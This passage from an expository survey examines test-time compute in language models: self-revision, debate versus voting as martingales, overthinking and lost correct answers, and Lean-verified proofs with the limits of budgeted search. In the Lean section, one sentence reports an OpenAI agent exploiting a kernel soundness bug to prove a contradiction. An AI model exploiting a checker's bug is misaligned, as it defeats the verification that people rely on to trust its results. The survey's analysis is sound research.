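The formula also assumes that the rates stay constant. Yang and colleagues found little change for Llama3-8B, but there is reason to expect some on a mixed set of questions, because the easily repaired mistakes go first and harder ones remain. Suppose that half of the 20 wrong answers in the example each have a 20% chance of repair in each round and the other half have none. CS in the first round is 0.10, as in the table, and the formula with an oracle predicts that accuracy will eventually reach 100%, but it would stop at 90%.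 An oracle prevents the loss of correct answers, but the system reaches full accuracy only if the model has some chance of repairing every mistake.

### Debate among copies of one model

Huang and colleagues found that debate among copies of a model was no better than a vote over the same number of answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) offer a mathematical explanation in *Debate or Vote*.

In one model of debate, each copy holds a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for every copy that gave that answer, including itself. Suppose five copies each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, a belief of 60% in the right answer. On average, three of the five will answer correctly, so the weights become 6 and 4 and the belief stays at 60%. If all five are right,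 the weights become 8 and 2 and the belief rises to 80%. If only one is right, it falls to 40%. A single debate can raise or lower the belief, but the average over many debates stays at 60%.

Such a quantity is called a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is the standard example. The proof requires each copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies it reads, including itself. This holds when identical copies all read one another, and when a model reads only its own last answer, so Choi and colleagues treat plain self-revision as a martingale too. It can fail when the copies are arranged in a ring and read only their neighbours, because their beliefs diverge. The martingale property can also be tested within one chain of thought, using the model's changing belief in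 an answer.

This conclusion follows mostly from the assumption that the copies only count answers, regardless of whether the arguments behind them are sound. A real model might rework the problem as it reads, and then the number of wrong answers it corrects need not equal the number of right answers it loses. Yang and colleagues' formula allows for this difference, so revision can change accuracy in their model but not in this one.

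Choi and colleagues had five copies of Qwen2.5-7B debate for five rounds and tracked their average accuracy. It stayed at about 80% on medical questions and rose from 82.3% to 83.4% on CommonsenseQA, but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on 126 formal logic questions. They describe the curves as essentially flat, but the nine-point fall looks too large to be chance, so debate probably reduced accuracy on formal logic.

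Averaged over seven benchmarks, a majority vote over the five first answers scored 76.9%, compared with 73.8% for the best form of debate and 72.1% for a single copy. For this model, voting's lead comes from 100 arithmetic questions, on which it scored 99% and that form of debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the two are about level, with voting at 73.2% and debate at 73.4%. With Llama3.1-8B, voting stays about two points ahead even without the arithmetic. Debate takes more compute than voting because every copy has to read and answer again, which is a reason to prefer voting even when the two score the same.

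An answer key improves the accuracy of debate, as it does for revision. When Choi and colleagues locked each Qwen copy's answer as soon as it was right, average accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. A version without a key, in which a copy keeps its answer if it agrees with the majority, reached 75.2%, which was better than ordinary debate but still below a plain vote.

### Giving a debate a direction

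Several papers from 2026 start from the martingale and add something that favours the right answer, such as confidence. In the example with weights of 3 and 2, suppose that copies weight each answer by its stated confidence, and that right answers carry an average weight of 1.5 and wrong ones 1. Three right answers then add 4.5 and two wrong ones add 2, so the belief rises from 60% to 65%. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected belief rises whenever confidence is higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones. If the copies are just as confident when they are wrong, the belief is a martingale again.

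Language models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to give accurate confidence scores and to consider each other's scores. Over six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 75.5% with this training, against 74.3% for voting and 70.3% for ordinary debate. Because training of any kind might explain some of that gain, they also trained a version without the reward for accurate confidence. When both versions started from a varied set of answers, the average was 76.0% with the reward and 74.0% without it.

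Their other proposal is a varied starting set, made by drawing ten answers and choosing five that include as many different ones as possible. With Qwen, this raised the share of debates in which at least one copy started with the right answer from 79% to 91%. The method tries to improve the odds at the start and leaves the martingale unchanged. Part of the increase comes from drawing twice as many answers, since the selection will almost always keep a right answer if there is one among the ten. The selection can also lower the share of right answers. If eight of the ten are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, the chosen five will include both wrong ones, so 60% of the starting answers will be right instead of 80%. Zhu and colleagues' proof assumes that greater variety never lowers the chance of success. In their ordinary debates, the correlation between variety and the gain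 from debating was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

Another way to favour the right answer is to make the copies better critics. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a private judgment to the model: after reading the others, each copy also puts some weight on the answer it finds most convincing. If this judgment adds one unit of weight and is right 80% of the time, the expected belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 61.8% in the example. If it is right 60% of the time, the expected belief stays at 60%. The judgment therefore helps only if it is right more often than the debaters already are.

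To train such critics, Liu and colleagues gave a model pairs of its own solutions, often with conflicting answers, and rewarded it for reaching the correct answer. On four mathematics benchmarks, five copies of Qwen3-8B-Base trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 54.2% by voting and 53.6% after a round of debate. With the new training, they scored 56.7% by voting and 61.6% after debate. The method needed correct answers only during training.

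Liu and colleagues expect the benefit to run out even with a good critic. Each round adds to the weights already accumulated, so the same judgment shifts the belief less, and the guaranteed gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The copies also come to agree because they have read the same text. By their formula, five voters whose answers correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones. In their experiments, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then declined on three of the four benchmarks.

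A debate can also avoid the symmetry. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, have one leading copy answer alone and consult a peer only when the probabilities of the words in its answer suggest doubt. On MATH500, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.2% this way with about 1,100 tokens per question, while a seven-way vote scored 86.4% with 5,200. The method got only four more questions right, but it used about a fifth of the tokens. Without the symmetry, the proof that debate is neutral no longer applies, but that doesn't prove that debate helps. To prove that their method improves accuracy, Yoa and colleagues have to assume that the leader becomes more likely to be right after it reads a right answer, and whether it does is the question at issue.

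The martingale result also covers only tasks with a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative writing has no such list and that judges score it on a continuous scale, so a debate could improve a story without contradicting the result.

### What a vote converges to

How often the model gives each answer limits how accurate a vote can be. Choi and colleagues prove that if the right answer to a question is the model's most likely one, the chance that a vote returns it approaches 100% as attempts are added. This holds even if the right answer comes up less than half the time. For example, a right answer that comes up 40% of the time will eventually win against wrong ones at 35% and 25%.

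The proof holds whether or not the winning answer is right. If the 40% answer is wrong, a large enough vote still returns it almost every time. Accuracy over a set of questions therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is right. That is why the vote in Bay and Yearick's experiment levelled off so far below coverage.

Accuracy can even fall on the way to this limit. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer on each attempt, and half are hard, with a 40% chance. For simplicity, each question has only one possible wrong answer.

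| Chance that the vote is right (illustrative) | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 101 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Hard questions | 40% | 35% | 32% | 2% |
| Whole test | 65% | 66% | 65% | 51% |

Voting over a few extra attempts raises accuracy because the gain on easy questions slightly exceeds the loss on hard ones. Beyond that, accuracy on easy questions has almost no room to improve, while accuracy on hard ones keeps falling because lucky correct answers become less likely to win the vote. A stopping rule that waits for a clear majority has the same weakness, since the majority that emerges on a hard question is wrong.

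### Whether more computation can add information

A more general argument that a model can't improve its answer by thinking rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. Suppose a message depends on a source, and someone writes a summary from the message alone. The summary can't contain more information about the source than the message did. Information here means how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

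*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies the inequality to models that pass messages to each other. A message written from one model's context can't hold more information about the correct answer than that context does, so a single model with the full context should do at least as well as a group working from messages. The same reasoning applies when a model reviews its own answer, because it writes the review from the context it already has.

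The argument is sound for facts about the outside world. Suppose a model is asked what year a small bridge opened, and nothing in its training or the question gives evidence for one year of the 1930s over another. It can review its answer, debate with copies of itself or take a thousand votes, but all of these use the same question and training, plus random numbers unrelated to the bridge. The copies may well agree on 1932, but only because they share a tendency to pick it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback, likewise concludes that internal feedback can't identify information missing from a model's knowledge.

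The inequality holds for questions that already imply their answers, but it is almost irrelevant to them. For example, the number 8,051 determines its two prime factors, so in the theorem's sense anyone who knows the number has complete information about the factors. But the theorem assumes unlimited computing power, and a reader without it has to do some work to find that the factors are 83 and 97.

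Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information by how well an observer with limited computing power can use it to make predictions. By this measure, computation can create information, although the data-processing inequality rules this out for Shannon information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different measure, also designed for such observers. *Information, Processes and Games* (2016) describes a physicist asking how computation could increase information when Shannon's theory forbids it. The paper's answer is that much of the value of computing lies in "getting rid of the hay-stack, leaving only the needle", and that an increase in information has to be understood relative to whoever uses the result.

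The same distinction weakens the argument about groups of models. The guarantee for a single model compares the best possible use of the context with the best possible use of the messages, and no real model achieves either. A short summary can help a model that loses track of a long context. *PACE* (2026), a study of when to use several agents, notes that the bound applies in practice only if both systems have the same token budget and the single model's reasoning doesn't deteriorate as its context grows. It also lists ways around the bound, such as giving the agents separate material or letting them use outside tools. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, similarly treat the inequality as an upper limit that doesn't determine which procedure works best within it.

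Models have learned some facts that they don't produce when asked. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) cites evidence that a model can encode the correct answer in its internal states and still consistently generate a wrong one. More reasoning might bring out such a fact, since the information is already there, but repeated sampling followed by a vote would not, because the model usually gives the wrong answer.

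The inequality therefore can't explain why a system needs a verifier. A proof checker adds no outside information either, because the text of a formal proof and the rules of logic already determine whether the proof is valid. The checker helps because it applies those rules without error, whereas a model reviewing its own proof may repeat the mistake it made while writing it. No such computation exists for the bridge's opening date, so someone has to look it up.

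## Does a model lose correct answers by reasoning longer?

A chain of thought has no separate rounds, so nothing marks the moment when a right answer turns into a wrong one. Researchers look for that moment by checking provisional answers against the answer key. Many conclude that reasoning models keep reasoning needlessly after reaching the right answer and sometimes abandon it. The evidence for needless reasoning is strong, but the evidence for abandoned answers is weaker than it looks, because some of the usual measurements would show a decline even if no answer ever got worse.

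### Wasted tokens and lost answers

In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example much like the ages problem, in which a model reached the answer after 500 tokens and then wrote 452 more. For each of the three models they tested on MATH-500, more than half of the correct responses continued past the step where the correct answer first appeared. How much text follows the answer depends heavily on the task. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that on a benchmark called CogniLoad, a median of 92% of a correct response came after the answer was available. On GSM8K and two logic benchmarks, the median was zero. *TERMINATOR* (2026), which trains a model to predict where to exit, finds that accuracy stays constant after the answer first appears, so the remaining text uses tokens without changing accuracy.

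In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) measured how reasoning past a correct answer harms accuracy, separately from the tokens it wastes. They requested a provisional answer at every line break and looked for chains that gave the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one. In one example, a model is asked which population would decrease if gulls disappeared. It correctly answers krill, then switches to herring, even though its own explanation has herring increasing. An oracle that stopped each chain at its first correct provisional answer raised Qwen3's accuracy from 55.8% to 77.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 58.3% to 91.7% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Nguyen and colleagues also found that, for all five models they tested, an oracle choosing among a few fixed token budgets was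 more accurate than full reasoning and used fewer tokens.

### Accuracy that falls as reasoning grows

Other experiments measure accuracy at different amounts of reasoning. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) ran two 32-billion-parameter models on 60 AIME problems at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model tried to finish early, they inserted "Wait", as Muennighoff and colleagues had done. The accuracy of the better model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000.

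That last fall is less than one problem out of 60. Zhou, Ling and colleagues put more weight on their counts of changed answers, but these do not fit their accuracy figures. From 8,000 tokens onward, they count 61 changes from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, which would lower accuracy on 60 problems by 30 points. Their accuracy table shows a rise of 1.1 points over the same range. Their reading of individual chains is more informative. In 54 of 80 chains that lost a right answer, the model explicitly reconsidered the answer and rejected it. In one, it changed a correct count of 220 arrangements to 198 to fix a supposed overcount.

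*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports a much larger drop in accuracy with the same kind of forcing. Accuracy rose at first, then fell from 87.3% to 70.3% as average thinking length grew from 1,100 to 15,980 tokens.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that accuracy can fall with longer reasoning even when the model is allowed to finish. They used tasks designed to expose this weakness and asked for more or less reasoning in the prompt. One question states that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85–90% of the time with long reasoning. When the distraction was Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%.

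In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. The effect of longer reasoning also varied between models. The performance of OpenAI's o3 stayed steady on the probability version of the counting task and improved with more reasoning on the Python version. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

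### Why a forecast of the final answer is not enough

Continuing to reason harms an answer when stop-now accuracy is higher than continue accuracy. Zhou, Rong and Lin call these the "commitment" and the "verdict", respectively. Stop-now accuracy depends partly on how the experimenter extracts the answer, and continue accuracy on how the chain would continue, including any limit on its length.

Predicting whether a chain will end with the right answer, as researchers often train classifiers to do, isn't enough to decide when to stop it. Suppose chains A and B each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but an answer taken now would be right 75% of the time from chain A and 25% of the time from chain B. Stopping now would raise accuracy by 25 points on chain A and lower it by 25 points on chain B. Even a classifier that estimated the chance of ending correctly exactly would give both chains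 the same score, so its scores couldn't be used to choose which one to stop.

Tracking the forecast over time doesn't solve the problem, because the average forecast can stay constant while the model loses correct answers. Suppose a chain's current answer is certainly right, but 30% of its possible continuations will lose it. An exact forecast of the final result starts at 70%. As the reasoning continues, the forecast rises to 100% in the continuations that keep the answer and falls to 0% in the ones that lose it. The average forecast stays at 70%, while average stop-now accuracy falls from 100% to 70%.

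The forecast is a martingale, like the average belief in Choi and colleagues' model of debate. If a fall were predictable, an exact forecast would already be lower. This is true whether further reasoning helps or hurts, so a steady forecast is not evidence that continuing is harmless. The expected loss from continuing is instead measured by stop-now accuracy minus continue accuracy, which is 30 points in this example.

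The proof applies to exact forecasts, which real classifiers don't produce. Zhou, Rong and Lin trained classifiers on the internal states of two models and found that changes in the forecast of the final result were about as predictable as changes in the estimated accuracy of stopping now. They could not establish why. Their main results come from scoring the answers directly, so they don't depend on these classifiers.

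### How the set of unfinished chains changes the curve

Many plots of accuracy against length average over the chains still running at each length. Chains on easy problems tend to finish early with correct answers, so the remaining chains are increasingly those that were already likely to fail. A made-up example with ten chains shows the effect.

| Illustrative chains | Number | Right at 1,000 tokens | Right at 2,000 tokens |
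|---|---|---|---|
| Finish between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Still running at 2,000 tokens | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 10 | 6 | 7 |

No right answer becomes wrong, and one wrong answer becomes right. But accuracy among unfinished chains falls from 60% (six of ten) to 40% (two of five). Zhou, Rong and Lin split such a change into two parts. The first comes from changed answers. Accuracy among the five remaining chains rose from 20% to 40%, a gain of 20 points. The second comes from the change in which chains are counted. At 1,000 tokens, accuracy was 60% among all ten chains but 20% among the five that remain, a loss of 40 points. The two parts add up to the 20-point fall.

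They then applied the split to real chains, mostly on the harder problems in MATH-500. They ran one chain per problem, with a limit of 4,096 tokens and a provisional answer every 512 tokens. The table shows some of the results. Every row except the last covers the second half of the budget, from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. "Distilled" models are small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

| Change in accuracy, in points | Unfinished chains, as usually plotted | From changed answers | From the changed set of chains |
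|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, OlympiadBench | −4.4 | +7.3 | −11.7 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

Wherever the usual curve falls, the change in which chains are included accounts for more than the whole fall, and the chains that kept going improved on average. This is less certain at the longest budget, where the 95% interval for the effect of changed answers runs from −4.4 to +21.8 points, so very long chains could still have a small net loss.

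Plotting accuracy against the length at which each chain ended has a similar flaw. For the two distilled Qwen models, accuracy fell by about nine points for every additional 512 tokens, but most of this drop came from chains that hit the token limit before finishing. Among chains that ended on their own, the drop was 2.4 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger. Zhou, Ling and colleagues plot accuracy of 71.9% for chains under 4,000 tokens and 44.7% for those over 12,000, and offer this as evidence that overthinking also affects natural chains. The long chains came mainly from hard problems, so this comparison can't show that length caused the errors.

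*Re²* (2026) drew 128 responses per problem and found that longer chains were less accurate even among responses to the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems don't explain the result. It suggests that long chains usually begin with a serious mistake, from which the model rarely recovers. A chain that goes wrong early has no correct answer to lose by continuing. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) supports this explanation. In ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25, but it was about zero between chains that followed the same plan and differed only in how fully they wrote it out.

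Length does seem to matter on questions that a model solves only some of the time. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds that accuracy on these questions peaks near or slightly below the average length of the correct responses. Length makes little difference on easy questions or hopelessly hard ones. The drop in accuracy at longer lengths could again come from chains that started badly.

### How often continuing loses a right answer

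A model could improve on average and still lose many correct answers, so Zhou, Rong and Lin tested for such losses directly. They identified every chain in which the 1.5B model gave a correct provisional answer within the first 2,048 tokens, and marked the first point where it did so. This gave 379 points, chosen regardless of how the original chains ended. They then sampled four new continuations from each point.

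Stopping at any of these 379 points would, by construction, have given the correct answer. The continuations ended correctly 96.4% of the time, so continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations ended correctly at 348 of the points, and at least two ended incorrectly at 13.

The losses came mostly from a few problems. At the 12 points where the original chain had ended with a wrong answer, only 47.9% of the new continuations kept the right answer, compared with 98.0% at all the other points. In a separate run of eight new chains for each of 367 problems, 3.4% of chains had a right answer early and a wrong one at the end, and ten problems produced 40% of these chains. So a loss often happens because the model is prone to abandon the right answer on that problem, rather than because of bad luck in one chain.

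Some of these losses may come from the token limit. In an earlier set of continuations from the same 12 points, 85 of 96 needed the cue for a final answer, usually because they had run out of tokens. Some may have been in the middle of a check that would have led to the right answer. But 3.3% of chains still lost an early right answer with a limit of 16,384 tokens, compared with 2.5% when the same chains were cut off at 4,096.

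Zhou, Rong and Lin also tried to make the model abandon its answer. At 90 of the points, they inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that it had made an error and giving a wrong value as the correct answer. When they took an answer immediately afterwards, it was correct 32.2% of the time and was the suggested wrong value 64.4% of the time. When they let the model continue, it ended with the correct answer 93.6% of the time, almost the same as the 94.4% without the inserted sentence.

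Stopping right after the hint would have lowered accuracy by about 61 points. A rule that reacts to a sudden change in the provisional answer might stop there, while a forecast of the final result would hardly have changed. The test also shows that these models can recover from an error in their own text, at least when they had worked out the right answer before the error.

### What an oracle would gain

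If a model seldom loses a correct answer by reasoning longer, perfect stopping can't add much accuracy. Zhou, Rong and Lin replayed several stopping rules on held-out chains, 110 from the 1.5B model and 80 from the 7B model. The oracle rule stopped each chain at its first correct provisional answer and let chains that never reached one run to the end.

| Stopping rule | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
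|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the chain finish | 77.3% | 2,808 | 77.5% | 3,015 |
| Oracle | 79.1% | 1,713 | 80.0% | 1,836 |
| Learned alarm for lost answers | 74.5% | 2,624 | 73.8% | 2,767 |
| Majority of provisional answers | 71.8% | 3,087 | 65.0% | 3,315 |
| Two provisional answers in a row agree | 65.5% | 1,625 | 61.3% | 1,535 |

The oracle gained 1.8 and 2.5 points, two chains in each case, and saved 39% of the tokens. On these problems, good stopping would mainly save tokens. None of the label-free rules tested, 44 versions on the smaller model and 21 on the larger, improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. The published methods they imitate could still do so. Some of those methods check the chain after every reasoning step, roughly ten times as often as the replay allowed. The replay also left out rules based on the model's confidence because the stored chains lacked the data for them.

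These gains are much smaller than the 22 and 33 points that Caldarella and colleagues found with an oracle on Qwen3. The models and questions differ, but so does the number of provisional answers. Qwen3's chains on AIME had 372 steps on average, and the oracle succeeded if any one of them yielded the right answer. Suppose a model's provisional answer has a 10% chance of being right at each of 30 steps, independently. The oracle would score 96%, because that is the chance that at least one answer is right. A system without the answer key would have only a 10% chance of being right, whichever step it stopped at. The random guesser had the same advantage on multiple-choice questions as the oracle has here.

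Provisional answers do fluctuate in this way. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that, on multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer changes and soon reverts about three times per chain. When Zhou, Rong and Lin took provisional answers every 256 tokens instead of every 512, the number of chains that appeared to lose a correct answer rose from five to seven out of 240. The two extra chains had each held the correct answer only briefly.

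Caldarella and colleagues argue against luck as the explanation. Lucky guesses should be more common when there is a list of options, but among image questions that the models solved at some point, they lost the right answer in 24% of the open-ended ones and only 11% of the multiple-choice ones. This is evidence against pure guessing, but open-ended questions may also be harder and lead to longer chains, which give the oracle more answers to pick from.

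They also report that about 100 steps after a model first gives the right answer, it has only about a 20% chance of still giving it. Yet on average 66.5% of their image-question chains ended correctly and 10.1% ended wrongly after an earlier right answer, so about 87% of the chains that ever had the right answer finished with it. The 20% must describe the few chains still running after so many steps, so this finding also shows the effect of unfinished chains. Their own test of early exit agrees with the replays too. Stopping once the provisional answer had stayed the same for five steps halved the length of the chains but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%.

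### Which reports of harm remain

Zhou, Rong and Lin conclude that the declining curves in the literature come largely from which chains remain in the average. This is convincing for curves that average over unfinished chains, and a similar argument covers comparisons between naturally short and long chains. But it doesn't account for the whole literature. *When More Thinking Hurts* and *Does Thinking More always Help?* block the model from stopping, so the chains that would have finished stay in the average. The 17-point fall in the latter therefore needs another explanation, most likely that repeated insertions of "Wait" prompt the model to reconsider an answer it was ready to give. The fall is good evidence against forcing a model to continue, but it reveals little about chains that continue without being forced.

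The results of Gema and colleagues also stand. They averaged over all the questions at every requested amount of reasoning, so no chain could drop out of the curve. But they generated new answers for each amount, so their curves don't show whether a model found a right answer and then lost it. The reasoning suggests that this sometimes happens, because the models considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractions. The distinction hardly matters to someone choosing how much reasoning to request, since less reasoning gave better answers to these questions. Their comparison of naturally short and long answers is weaker evidence. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest of five answers to 30% for the longest, but the longest may have gone wrong at the start.

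*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) finds that failed attempts left in a chain bias the reasoning that follows, and that removing them substantially improves accuracy. Continuing to reason can still improve accuracy on average, even if the chain would have done better without its failed attempts.

The low rate of loss was measured on mathematics problems with open models of at most 8 billion parameters, and it may not carry over to harder problems. Zhou, Rong and Lin ran the 1.5B model on AIME and saw no losses in 120 chains, but only 12 of those chains had a right answer early enough to count, so the true rate among such chains could be as high as about 25%. They also did not test questions with distractions, where Gema and colleagues saw large models do worse with more reasoning. Sampling new continuations from the points where a model has already counted two fruits would show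 how often it then loses the answer.

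## What does a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer settle?

A system with a sound verifier, like one with an oracle, can't lose a correct answer by working longer. A proposer, such as a language model, produces a candidate and the verifier checks it. If the verifier accepts the candidate, the system returns it and stops; otherwise, the proposer tries again.

The proposer can be very unreliable. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is about 63% after 1,000 attempts and 99.3% after 5,000. Unlike with a majority vote, extra attempts can't lower the chance of returning the right answer. If the proposer never produces a right answer, the system returns no answer rather than a wrong one.

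### Proofs that a computer checks

The clearest examples come from mathematics, with Lean as the verifier. A formal proof has so many steps that a computer normally checks it, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Every proof in Lean must pass a check by a small program called the kernel.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time when a smooth force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, having exchanged 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. The agents had settled on their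 proof before Lean accepted it, but once Lean did, nobody needed to read their messages to know whether the proof was correct.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) Checking the proof was far quicker than finding it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that con-leche, an independently written checker, checked the whole exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

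Explaining the proof takes longer. Rubinstein's (2026) *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* is a 265-page guide written with the help of AI models. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 other statements but doesn't yet prove any of them. Stopping at the first accepted proof also doesn't produce a short one. A version of about 76,000 lines appeared five days after the original.

Some checkers did not accept this correct proof at first. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker declined it because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. A third checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

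### The statement that Lean accepts

Lean can check whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement means what its author intended. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

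This mistake is harmless, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a condition accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the statement would be vacuously true and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it.

A file can also contain a correct proof of something less than the advertised result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena counts about 290 results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

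The Riemann hypothesis was easier to check in this respect because its formal statement existed before the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had included it in their work on Mathlib. The statement is that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Other results need far more reading. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the author of the Xena post had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

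Calling the verifier sound also assumes that its program has no bug that lets it accept a false proof. Kang and Kim (2026) note in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that two releases of Lean in 2026 fixed soundness bugs in the kernel, and that an OpenAI agent had turned one bug into two ways of proving a contradiction, from which any statement follows. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked to. The Riemann proof also passed several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of them, including Breitner's con-leche, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. That proof relies on set theory being consistent, which mathematicians assume but can't prove without assuming something stronger.

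### When to give up

A sound verifier lets a system recognize success, but it doesn't indicate when to abandon a search. In August 2026, Anthropic published a new result that Claude had found during an unsuccessful attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who concluded from the failure that no proof existed would have been shown wrong within three months.

OpenAI had to make this kind of decision while its agents were running. It had started them on all the open Millennium Prize problems, including Navier–Stokes. When a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. It was judging where the agents were most likely to find a proof. Lean could not help with that judgment, because a failed attempt at one proof does not establish whether another exists.

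A successful search produces a witness, a finite object that settles the question once someone checks it. For example, 83 is a witness that 8,051 is not prime, because it divides 8,051 exactly, and a proof is a witness that a statement is provable. Logicians call the claim that some candidate passes a check a Σ1 statement. The claim that no candidate passes, such as "no proof exists", is a Π1 statement, and a list of failed attempts settles it only if the list includes every possible candidate.

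Sometimes a system can check every candidate. To show that 8,053 is prime, it only needs to try dividing by each whole number from 2 to 89, since any larger factor would be paired with a smaller one. None divides it evenly, so 8,053 is prime. A search for a proof generally has no such limit, because the shortest proof of a statement may be longer than any the system has tried.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem has no general solution. In modern terms, no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A completed run proves that a program stops, but there may be no finite proof that a program runs forever. Such a proof does exist for some programs, such as one whose only instruction is to repeat itself. Logicians call a class of problems undecidable if no program can sort all of them into those that have an answer and those that don't. The problems of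 finding a proof for each statement form such a class in any consistent theory with enough arithmetic.

Kang and Kim use this to show what a search with a sound verifier can establish. For each problem, a proposer produces a sequence of candidates, and a program checks each one. A budget sets how many candidates to try. It can be any size and can differ between problems, provided a program can compute it in advance. The system answers "yes" at the first candidate that passes and "no" if the budget runs out.

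A search with a limited number of checks always ends if each check ends. Every "yes" is right, because the system has a witness. But if the class of problems is undecidable, the system answers "no" to infinitely many problems that have a solution.

To prove this last part, suppose the system gave a wrong "no" on only finitely many problems. A new program could then store those problems in a table, answer "yes" to any problem in the table, and otherwise run the search. It would be right about every problem in the class, which is impossible if the class is undecidable. Nobody needs to know what the table contains, since the contradiction follows from its existence.

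Removing the budget removes the wrong answers, but then the search may never end.

| Search with a sound verifier | "Yes" | "No" | Does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, finite list of candidates | Always right | Always right | Always |
| Undecidable class, with a budget | Always right | Wrong on infinitely many problems | Always |
| Undecidable class, without a budget | Always right | Never given | Only if it finds an answer |

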